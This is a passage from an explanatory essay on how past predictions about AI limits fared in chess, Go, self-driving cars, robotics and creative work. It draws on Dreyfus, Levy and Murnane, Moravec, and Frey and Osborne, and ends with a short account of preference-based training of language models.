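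He did better near the end of the paper, where he suggested that a chess player who could have a machine count out the possible moves would be "a formidable opponent". Kasparov played the first serious match of that kind in 1998, and for some years afterwards, teams of people and computers could beat a person or a computer playing alone.

### Lighthill and Hofstadter

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most of the country's university research. He presented his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", which makes a general method that solves a small problem hopelessly slow on a larger one, so people have to supply detailed knowledge of each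 problem. Even with such knowledge, chess programs played only as well as a good amateur.

According to Wikipedia's *Lighthill report*, Lighthill expected that within 25 years researchers would abandon the whole effort to build general-purpose robots and programs. That period ended in 1998, a year after Deep Blue defeated Kasparov. But Deep Blue is not evidence against him, because its makers built it only to play chess.

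In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered "No". He thought that machines might one day beat every human player, but only as "programs of general intelligence", which might turn down a game by saying "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He assumed that the judgement a chess champion needs is inseparable from the rest of human intelligence. He presented the prediction as speculation that he might revise. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979. In 1996, after an earlier version of Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

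### How search succeeded in chess

Chess programs improved mainly by examining more moves and by skipping those that could not affect the decision. The standard method for skipping moves, alpha-beta pruning, requires no insight into chess. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves it at least level. It then considers move B and finds that the first reply it examines would win the program's queen. The program can reject B without examining the other 34 replies, because the opponent could always choose the one that wins the queen, which makes B worse than A.

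This kind of pruning never changes the program's choice of move, so it avoids Dreyfus's complaint that heuristics throw out good moves. If the program happens to look at the best moves first, it needs to examine only about

2 × 35⁴ ≈ 3 million

final positions to look eight moves ahead, instead of 35⁸ ≈ 2.3 trillion. At Deep Blue's top speed of about 200 million positions a second, this cuts the time from three hours to about 0.015 seconds. The saving is smaller in practice because the order is never perfect.

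Dreyfus was right that the work still grows exponentially, but each extra move ahead now multiplies it by about six (the square root of 35) rather than 35. Computers were also getting exponentially faster. If their speed doubles every 18 months, a program can look one move further ahead about every four years.

The circular definition of "danger" did not stop the programs either. A program can judge positions crudely if it looks far enough ahead, because a piece that is in danger now will be missing from the board a few moves later. To avoid stopping at a misleading moment, the program searches until no captures remain, then adds up the pieces and other features.

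Deep Blue combined these methods with hundreds of chips designed for chess. Martin and Williams also point to its store of 700,000 games by strong players. When a position from the store came up, the program favoured moves that had worked well before, and it sometimes played one without searching. They note that Dreyfus had not considered this way of using human skill, which doesn't require anyone to state rules. They call it the crucial factor in Deep Blue's success, which is probably too strong, because stored games help only when a position has occurred before, and most games reach new positions long before they end.

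Dennett later questioned the contrast between Deep Blue's search and Kasparov's thinking. In an essay quoted by Boing Boing (2007), he described Kasparov's brain as "a massively parallel search engine" that is very good at ignoring unpromising lines. He may be right, but nobody has shown that the brain works this way. Even if Dreyfus was right about how people play, his prediction failed, because a machine could beat them by choosing moves differently.

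The timing surprised some experts but not others. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that a year earlier he had told his Yale students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. David Levy, a Scottish chess champion who worked on game-playing programs, was much more accurate. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. He later predicted that a program would first beat a reigning world champion in 1997, as he writes in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*.

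### Why Go seemed so far away

The success in chess did little to change expectations for Go. In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a keen Go player, told the *New York Times* that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go — maybe even longer". He had good reason to think the task was hard, since by his account a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

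Go was difficult for machines partly because it has so many possible moves. With perfect pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue could search twelve moves ahead in chess in 18 seconds, but the same search in Go would take four weeks. Search alone was enough only on tiny boards. R&D World reports that a program called MIGOS solved Go on a five-by-five board, while the normal board is nineteen by nineteen. Erik van der Werf, who wrote MIGOS, turned to learning for larger boards.

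Judging a position was perhaps the greater obstacle. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on which groups will survive and how much territory they will surround. Levy noted that strong players often prefer a position because it has "better shape" but cannot explain or measure this for a programmer. He concluded that programmers who could not get this knowledge from experts would make slow progress, and he expected a program at world-champion level in about 2035.

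In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom found a way round part of this problem. To judge a position, his program Crazy Stone played many partly random games from it to the end and counted how many each side won. It then spent more time on the moves that were doing well. The method, called Monte Carlo tree search, does not require anyone to define good shape. Within a few years, programs using it could beat strong amateurs.

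*June 2012*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a gathering where a moderator asked the audience when computers would beat the best Go players. The guest list included 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Only one audience member said it would take less than ten years. The vote is weak evidence, because many people never raised their hands, and some seem to have taken "ten years" to mean "within ten years" and others "about ten years from now".

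A commenter on the post extrapolated from the figures of the time. Programs had been gaining about one handicap stone a year for decades, and the best was less than five stones weaker than the best people, so the trend suggested that programs would catch up in about 2017. This was better than most experts' forecasts, although he worked it out after the event.

In *Go-bot, Go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) thought that random sampling might finally bring success. In spring 2014 Crazy Stone beat a top professional who had given it a four-stone start, and *Wired* asked Coulom when a machine would win without one. He answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions. A machine won without a handicap two years later.

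### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its two neural networks supplied the judgement that nobody had managed to write down as rules. Silver and colleagues explain them in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016).

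The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. Its makers trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players to predict the move the player chose. After training, its first choice matched the player's 57 per cent of the time. A copy of the network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.

The value network takes in a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, along with the results of the games they came from. Each position came from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself. Using many positions from the same game had worked badly, because they were so similar that the network tended to memorise the result.

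Neither network looks ahead, so AlphaGo combined them with a version of Coulom's tree search. Each trial starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest score, roughly

score = Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of earlier trials of that move, P is its probability according to the policy network, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of trials of all the moves together, and c is a constant. When the trial reaches a new position, the value network estimates the winner. AlphaGo also played one quick, crude game from there to the end, gave the two results equal weight, and used their average to update Q for every move on the path.

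This example uses invented figures for a position with three possible moves after 100 trials. Here c is 1, and results range from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | P | Trials (n) | Average result (Q) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.699 | 80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.3 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The search tries B next, because B has done slightly better than A and has had fewer trials. C's score rises as N grows, so the search would get to C after about 300,000 trials if the averages for A and B stayed the same. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move with the most trials.

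The policy network does something like Dreyfus's zeroing in. If it puts nearly all the probability on five moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead involves about 5⁸ ≈ 390,000 sequences instead of 15 million trillion. With the value network, the search doesn't have to reach the end of the game. And because the formula never rules out a move completely, the search can correct the policy network's mistakes if it has enough time.

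ChessBase's *Forget chess* had predicted that Go would fall to "a number-crunching brute force solution", as chess had. But AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, according to Silver and colleagues, though its training took a vast amount of calculation. When the reporter who had quoted Hut in 1997 wrote to him again, Hut replied that he had been "way off", according to the reporter's article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted. Levy said that he had not allowed for DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, deciding to work on Go. But he had also assumed that programmers had to get the experts' knowledge by asking them, whereas DeepMind got it from records of their games.

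Wikipedia's *Computer Go* reports that in October 2017 DeepMind announced a version of AlphaGo that had trained only by playing itself. That December the company described AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method, given only the rules. For these three games, a general method no longer needed the detailed human knowledge that Lighthill had thought it would always need.

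People can still win some games. Lee won the fourth game of his match with a move that AlphaGo had given about a one in ten thousand chance of being played, so its search had hardly covered it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues describe training a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to build a ring of stones that KataGo misjudged, and an amateur who copied the trick won 14 games out of 15. Dreyfus's remark that there would always be games that people can win has held up in Go so far, but his view of what digital computers could achieve has not, since KataGo beats the best professionals when they play normally.

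### Whether learning proved Dreyfus right

The best defence of Dreyfus is that he had attacked programs made of explicit rules, and that later programs succeeded by learning to recognise patterns, which he had said the older ones could not do. In 2007 he said, "I figure I won and it's over". Wikipedia's *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who thought that time had proved the "accuracy and perceptiveness" of some of Dreyfus's comments.

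Dreyfus's paper describes skill at Go well. He wrote that the game requires "global intuition and detailed counting out", which is a fair description of a policy network and a tree search. Programmers never turned what strong players told them into a champion program. Dreyfus also quoted Shannon's suggestion that some problems might need a computer that works with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong and colleagues treat the paper mainly as a criticism of the methods of 1965, and on that reading it was impressively accurate.

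But Dreyfus also claimed that nobody could analyse intelligent behaviour into "discrete and determinate operations", even approximately. AlphaGo ran on ordinary digital hardware, and its networks performed only such operations, mostly multiplying and adding numbers. Nobody could state the rules for playing Go well, such as what makes a good shape, but programmers could state exact rules for adjusting a network's parameters, and those were enough.

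He had also considered learning. His paper discusses Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved with practice, and a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that invented its own tests for recognising patterns. He granted that the second program had some success but called mechanical recognition "a rigid process of brute-force enumeration". When neural networks became popular again in the 1980s, he took them more seriously than rule-based programs but doubted that the networks would generalise as people do.

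The reply also fails for chess. Deep Blue learned very little, and it beat the world champion mainly by counting out possibilities, which Dreyfus had thought insufficient.

His main argument in 1997 was about everyday life, where there is no fixed list of what might matter. His example in 1965 was a bet on a horse race, whose result might depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or on a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. AlphaGo does not test this argument, because the rules of Go, like those of chess, fix what can matter. In the 2016 article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that AlphaGo could not even transfer its skill to a similar game with different rules.

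## The argument from rules nobody can write down: driving and manual work

Strong Go players recognise a good shape but cannot say how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this kind of skill in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), writing that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was driving. Someone can study the theory of the motor car for years and still be unable to drive. An excellent driver may not know how he judges the speed of an approaching lorry.

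Economists later used this point to work out which tasks computers could take over. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. They reasoned that a computer does only what its program specifies, so it could not do tasks whose rules people did not understand well enough to program. They called these tasks "nonroutine" and gave the examples of driving through city traffic and reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque.

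A computer does only what its program specifies, but a program can specify how to learn a task instead of how to do it. Bar-Hillel's demonstration did not rule this out either. Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks in a footnote but said such software had so far played little part in the spread of computers. That was true of the economy as a whole, but in 1998 Yann LeCun and three colleagues had reported that a system built around their neural networks was reading several million cheques a day. People read the cheques it could not, so the claim that the task was beyond machines may have held for the worst handwriting.

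The classification also separated manual tasks from those that consist of handling information, which gave four groups.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and dealing with people | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace workers. | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing. Computers make workers more productive. |
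| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers make little difference. |

The classification was mainly meant to explain the past, and it did that well. Autor and colleagues scored American jobs for how much of each kind of task they involved, and set the average for 1960 at 50. By 1998 the average had risen to 59 for nonroutine analysis and 62 for nonroutine dealings with people, while routine information work had fallen to 44. These shifts were largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. Nonroutine manual work fell further, to 41, even though computers could do hardly any of it.

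### How strong the claim about driving was

Levy and Murnane (2004) presented the argument to a wider audience in *The New Division of Labor*. Its best-known example, which Susskind (2017) quotes in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, is a bakery truck driver turning left in front of oncoming vehicles. A programmer could begin with a video camera and other sensors. But the driver has to take so much into account that Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine" anyone working out rules that would reproduce what he does. This turn is an unprotected left when no green arrow holds back the other traffic, and Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* describes it as one of the hardest manoeuvres for any driver.

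In *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, Levy and Murnane (2005) gave two reasons why the left turn was hard to program. What the driver sees, hears and feels was hard to put into a form a computer could use, and nobody was likely to find the rules for processing it. They counted as "rules" both those a programmer writes down and those a computer estimates from past cases, such as a formula for predicting which borrowers will default on a mortgage. They named neural networks as one way of finding the second kind. They put the left turn and writing a legal brief in a separate group of tasks, for which "at least today" neither kind of rule was available. So they had considered learning from data and thought it did not yet extend to driving.

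This is a no-known-method claim. "Hard to imagine" is closer to a no-prospect claim, but they gave no date and did not say that the task was impossible. They wrote in the same book that the boundary between human and computer work "shifts as computer scientists expand what computers can do". Autor and colleagues were equally careful, saying that programmers could not "at present" describe the necessary skills in rules and that nonroutine thinking did "not (yet)" lend itself to computers.

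Later summaries dropped these qualifications. The MIT News headline *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write* omits "yet". In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that the earlier book "asserts" that driving in traffic is not automatable. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), they gave a milder version, that driving would remain a human task "for the foreseeable future". Economists did something similar in their formal models. Susskind distinguishes a weak reading of the classification, that machines are better at routine tasks than at nonroutine ones, from a strong reading, that they cannot do nonroutine tasks. He finds both in the literature, often in the same paper, but says that the formal models mostly use the strong one.

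### From the desert to the city

In March 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US armed forces, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself along a route of about 140 miles in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles entered the final, and the best of them, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after little more than seven miles. DARPA repeated the race in October 2005 over 132 miles with a prize of $2 million. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours.

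Stanley succeeded partly because it learned what safe ground looks like from examples, without a person having to explain it. Its makers had someone drive it across rough ground and treated the ground it had covered as safe. An algorithm then adjusted the program's settings to fit those examples.

Susskind correctly writes that a type of driverless car appeared two years after Autor and colleagues had classed driving as nonroutine. But he adds in a footnote that the early cars had a low level of autonomy, and the desert course had no oncoming traffic to turn across. The 2007 race is better evidence. DARPA held it on a disused air base laid out as a town, and six teams finished the final. One of the qualifying tests required the vehicles to turn left across a stream of cars with human drivers, three years after Levy and Murnane had found the rules for such a turn hard to imagine. However,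 the human drivers were professionals following a set circuit, and there were no pedestrians.

### The dates that companies missed

Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and by 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford were treating driving as a task that computers could take over. Most of the wrong predictions about driving over the next few years were too optimistic.

| Forecast | What happened |
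|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will have self-driving cars within five years | Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, carried selected passengers in 2017 with a test driver at the wheel. It offered driverless rides to the public in 2020. |
| Ford, 2016: a taxi without a steering wheel in 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing the system for Ford, closed in 2022. |
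| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip. |
| General Motors, 2017: a driverless taxi service in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the service in 2019, opened it in 2022 and stopped in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. |
| Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. |

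Left turns were a large part of the difficulty. In 2017 John Leonard, who works on self-driving vehicles at MIT, said they were near the top of his list of challenges (*No left turn for autonomous vehicles?*, Electronic Design, 2017). Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, expected cars to take five to ten years to perfect left turns (*Avoiding Left Turns*, 2017).

Suppose that a turn across oncoming traffic takes five seconds and that a car is approaching at 60 km/h. The car will cover about 83 metres in that time, or 121 metres if the driver accelerates at 3 m/s². A cautious program has to allow for that acceleration, but the gaps in heavy traffic may be only 50 metres, so it will wait for ever. Sam, who writes the newsletter *Apperceptive*, explains that a system based on the physics of moving objects almost never predicts that it can turn safely. People manage because they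 also judge whether the oncoming driver is willing to let them go.

Waymo's test vans were too cautious. *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* describes how they hesitated at an unprotected left turn near the company's office in Chandler, Arizona, where several neighbours said they hated the vans. A program that brakes less readily can fail to stop for real dangers. Uber's test cars often detected objects that were not there, and a car that brakes for all of them is unusable. So Uber left it to the person in the driving seat to brake for real dangers, according to *New NTSB report is out*, a commentary on the federal investigation. In March 2018 the person in one of the cars was watching a video when it hit and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

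In a 2017 essay about unusual traffic situations, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected "a very long time" before cars with this degree of autonomy were on the streets, especially with nobody inside. His forecast was much more accurate than Brin's or Musk's. But Waymo began serving the public in part of the Phoenix area only three years later, so "very long" was probably too pessimistic for a limited area with good weather.

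### What driverless taxis do now

In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu had reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in a week in October 2025. Nobody sits at the wheel of these cars. Waymo employs people who provide guidance when a car's software cannot resolve a situation, but they do not steer the car.

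The most detailed peer-reviewed study of safety is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It compares Waymo's driving up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimates for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, including those during left turns. They had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, but there were so few of these that the true reduction could be anywhere from 39 to 99 per cent.

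The researchers work for Waymo, and their figures for human drivers come from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the figures have to be adjusted. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re counted insurance claims instead. Over 25 million miles, it found two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo employees took part in that study too, but only a very large error would reverse the result.

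Deaths are harder to compare. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. If a fleet had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in m hundred million miles would be

e^(−1.2 × m)

which falls below 5 per cent only when m reaches 2.5. Even a fleet with no deaths at all would therefore have to drive 250 million miles before one could be 95 per cent confident that it was safer in this respect, more than four times the distance in the 2025 study.

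The cars still make mistakes that few competent drivers would make. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had driven round a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin then reported about 20 similar cases, some of them after Waymo had changed the software. In December the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Every American driver learns to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, and the rule is in the driver's handbook. The taxis were breaking it even though they had mastered the turn that seemed to depend on unstated rules.

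Waymo has disproved the claim that left turns across traffic cannot be automated, at least in the cities where it operates. But Levy and Murnane's claim was about the methods of 2004, and it still holds. The vehicles in that year's desert race could not have turned left across traffic, since most could hardly follow a dirt track.

### Autor's defence and Susskind's objection

David Autor returned to the subject in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), when Google's cars had driven hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads. He still thought people's inability to state the rules was the main obstacle to automation, but he described two ways around it.

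One was to change the surroundings so that a machine needs less flexibility. Google's car compared its sensor data with a detailed, hand-prepared map of every lane, signal and sign. Autor concluded, in a passage that Susskind quotes, that the car was "more akin to a train running on invisible tracks" than to a human driver. He was right about how much the map mattered, and the need for one is one reason driverless taxis have spread city by city. But the left turn was hard because of the other traffic, and a map cannot show where other cars will be in five seconds.

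The other way was to let machines learn from examples, "inferring the rules that we tacitly apply". In a small experiment at the California Institute of Technology, for example, Walton, Del Vecchio and Murray had people steer robots by remote control through a model intersection. They then used an algorithm to work out the drivers' rules from the robots' movements. Different drivers used similar rules, and their behaviour was to some extent predictable.

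Susskind objects that a machine need not find the rules that people follow, because other rules may work as well or better. Deep Blue, for example, did not choose its chess moves the way Kasparov did. Susskind also cites a program that classified photographs of skin as accurately as dermatologists after training on 129,450 images. He describes it as searching those images for similar cases, which is not quite right, because a trained network uses only its parameters and not the images themselves. Still, no dermatologist learned the job that way, and people can rely on the program's answers without first showing that its method resembles a doctor's. On this view, the economists were wrong to treat Polanyi's correct point about people as a limit on machines.

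Waymo's experience supports Susskind. In *Learning to Drive*, Waymo (2018) described a network that it had trained purely to imitate human drivers. The network got stuck behind a parked car and could not recover after straying from its path. Good drivers rarely stray, so their driving contains few examples of how to get back. The engineers then added artificial examples of such situations, along with penalties for outcomes such as collisions, and the network learned to handle both situations. It was not only inferring the drivers' tacit rules, because it needed examples that no driver had supplied. Some companies also wrote rules themselves, including nuTonomy, which was developing cars that followed explicit rules in formal logic (World Economic Forum, 2017).

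Autor and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. In 2003 they called it "a fallacy" to assume that a computer must reproduce everything a person does to take over that person's task. They pointed out that cash machines had replaced much of a bank teller's work without making polite conversation, but they did not apply the same reasoning to driving.

Autor's defence also means that no success by a machine can count against the classification, because any task that machines learn to do can be called "more routine than we realised". The classification therefore no longer predicts anything. Susskind's replacement has the same weakness. He proposes that machines will take over "routinisable" tasks, meaning those for which somebody can find rules that let a machine do them, whether or not people use those rules. This is true almost by definition, and it gives no way to tell in advance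 which tasks are routinisable.

Autor himself has become less certain. The subtitle of Autor (2022), *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, goes from "unbridled enthusiasm" to "qualified optimism" to "vast uncertainty".

### Moravec's paradox

A different guide to what is hard for machines, now called *Moravec's paradox*, has lasted better. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has made the brain extremely good at both, without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it seems difficult to us only because we are not very good at it.

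Levy and Murnane noted the same contrast. A four-year-old can easily cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl, but in 2004 this was still an unsolved problem for machines, which had played good chess for decades. Levy and Murnane nevertheless classified both legal writing and cleaning buildings as nonroutine. Moravec's observation suggests that machines would learn the writing first, and they did. Language models now draft legal documents every day, while people still clean office buildings.

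Moravec expected machines to catch up with humans as computers became more powerful, and in 1999 he predicted robots with human abilities by about 2040. He ranked tasks by how hard they would be for machines, and recent results with robots test that ranking.

Robots have improved fastest at moving on legs. In April 2025, Beijing held a half marathon for humanoid robots on a prepared course. The winner took two hours and forty minutes and needed several battery changes, and most of the entrants did not finish. A year later, a robot made by the phone company Honor finished in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record.

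Robots have welded cars for decades because engineers arrange for every part to arrive in exactly the same place. Robots can now do more varied work too. In *Stow* (2025), Hudson and colleagues at Amazon describe one that pushes products of many shapes into crowded fabric shelves. It had done this more than 500,000 times in a working warehouse, about as fast as people do. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a humanoid robot from the company Figure placed more than 90,000 metal sheets in a welding fixture in 2025, by the company's own count. The BMW work is weak evidence against Moravec, because the sheets and the fixture were always the same and an ordinary robot arm could probably have done the job.

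Homes are harder, because each one is different and nobody arranges the dishes to suit a robot. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a robot in homes that had not appeared in its training. It could put dishes in a sink and tidy a bedroom, though it did not always succeed. By November the company had a version that learned from its own mistakes, and it ran an espresso machine for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry for two hours. In January 2026 Figure released a video in which a humanoid spends four minutes emptying and refilling a dishwasher with nobody controlling it, though a single video does not show how often the robot fails.

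Robots have done less well in independent tests. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which Stanford researchers organised, teams programmed a simulated robot to do 50 household jobs. The winning entry scored 26 per cent, including partial credit for unfinished jobs. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid from the company 1X, it took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. A person wearing a headset controlled it throughout, which suggests that the robot's hands and body, and not only its software, are part of the problem.

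In 2022 a Google robot correctly carried out 74 per cent of about a hundred requests in a mock office kitchen, some of them to fetch food and drinks. A good robot can now cross a room and pick up an apple, but nobody would trust it to do so as reliably as a four-year-old in just any house, with children or dogs in the way.

So Moravec's order of difficulty still holds for hands in unfamiliar places, though no longer for legs on a road. His explanation is less certain. Part of the pattern may be selection, because people notice tasks that are easy for them and hard for machines more than tasks that are easy or hard for both. Another explanation is a shortage of examples. Language models learned from trillions of words that people had already written for other reasons, but there is no comparable record of how hard a hand grips a wet glass. Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of data from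 mobile robots in homes for its test of April 2025. If data is the main obstacle, household robots could improve quickly once enough of them are in use. Driverless cars had an advantage because a test car with a person at the wheel can collect data on any street from its first day, whereas a robot that takes five minutes to load three things into a dishwasher can collect data only where people are willing to keep it in the kitchen.

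## The argument from creativity and social skill

Nobody can write down the rules for a good poem or for a left turn across traffic. People doubted that machines could create anything long before there were electronic computers. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace translated Menabrea's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, which described a programmable mechanical calculator that Babbage had designed but never finished building. In her notes to the translation, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

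Lovelace was less sceptical than this sounds. In an earlier note she supposed that if somebody could express the relations between musical notes in a form the engine could handle, it might compose elaborate music of any length. She would presumably have credited the music to whoever worked out the rules of harmony.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought it a fallacy to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer can therefore write every line of a program without knowing what it will produce. Turing also pointed out that a person's original work may develop from what his teachers taught him.

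Surprise is a low standard, however, because a program that picks letters at random will fill a page with new text that nobody wants to read. This disproves Lovelace's remark if it means that machines cannot make anything new, but not if it means that they cannot make anything new that people value.

### From remark to forecast

Frey and Osborne (2013) based their job forecast in *The Future of Employment* on this distinction. They thought machines that learn from data had made the routine-task classification outdated, and expected such machines to be able to do almost any task that didn't require creativity, social intelligence, or careful handling of objects in cluttered places.

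Frey and Osborne thought creativity was hard to automate because somebody would have to state what people value clearly enough to put it into a program, and people disagree about what they value and change their minds. They did not regard novelty as the obstacle, since the program AARON had already made thousands of drawings and David Cope's program EMI composed music in the styles of known composers. They thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the next decades "in the absence of engineering solutions" to the problem of stating what people value, so their prediction made an exception in case such solutions were found.

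Frey and Osborne made a plainer claim about social skill, predicting that machines would soon do legal writing and drive trucks but would not soon do the work of persuading people. Even conversation by text alone was too hard for the programs of the time, which regularly failed to pass for human in an annual competition. Frey and Osborne attributed this to common sense knowledge that people find hard to articulate and that somebody would have to give the machine. Bar-Hillel had assumed the same about knowledge of the sizes of boxes and pens.

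To turn these ideas into numbers, they used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that scores what each occupation requires. They chose nine scores:

- for handling objects: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces
- for creativity: originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- for social skill: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others

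With a group of machine learning researchers, they then labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if the best equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. A statistical model learned how the labels depended on the nine scores and gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation,

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

where f is a number that the model computes from the scores. An f of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and an f of −3 gives about 5 per cent. The model assumes that occupations with similar scores have similar values of f, so an unlabelled occupation ends up close to the labelled ones it resembles.

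Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on half the labels and having it predict the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the model assigned the first a higher probability about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that the experts labelled consistently, but it doesn't show that they were right about the future.

The best-known result was that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70 per cent, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Many commentators took this as a warning of mass unemployment, although Frey and Osborne had explicitly declined to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take. Verso Books' *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* points out that mass unemployment had not come by 2020.

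The model's estimates sometimes differed from Frey and Osborne's own judgements. They had labelled maids and housekeeping cleaners as not automatable, but the model gave them a 69 per cent probability of automation. They wrote that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable", but the model gave applications developers a probability of 4.2 per cent. The model used only the nine scores, and it had learned from the labels to associate originality with low risk. Low-risk occupations averaged 51 for originality and 48 for persuasion, while high-risk occupations averaged 32 for both. Average manual dexterity was higher in high-risk occupations, at 36, than in low-risk ones, at 22. Manual dexterity therefore did little to lower an occupation's estimated risk, although Frey and Osborne had named it as an obstacle to automation.

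They treated the ranking as a rough timetable. Machines would first take over most work in transport, offices and factories. Progress would then slow while engineers dealt with the harder manual tasks, and creative and social work would be automated last.

Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne (2015), in *Creativity vs. Robots*, looked at creative work in more detail. They labelled 120 occupations as creative or not, using the British government's list to identify the creative ones, and trained a similar model to classify the rest. By this measure, 21 per cent of American workers and 24 per cent of British workers had highly creative jobs. Of these, 86 per cent in the United States and 87 per cent in Britain were at low or no risk of automation, and none were at high risk.

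Bakhshi and colleagues wrote that this strongly confirmed the intuition that creative jobs are safer. The confirmation is weak because both models used O\*NET scores. The 2013 model had already learned to associate originality with jobs that machines could not do, and originality is also a large part of what makes a job creative. An occupation that scored high on originality was therefore likely to be rated both creative and safe, whatever machines could do.

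### Learning what people value

Frey and Osborne's own method suggests a way to avoid having to state what people value. They labelled example occupations and had a program find the pattern, instead of writing a rule for recognising an automatable occupation.

Companies now train language models to write what people like in much the same way. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network learns from many such choices to give each answer a score s, so that the probability of somebody preferring answer A to answer B is

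1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

This is the function Frey and Osborne used, with the difference between two scores in place of f. If one poem scores 2 and another scores 1, people should prefer the first about 73 per cent of the time. Further training adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Nobody has to explain what makes one poem better than another, and the model has already learned much from text by people who were trying to write well.

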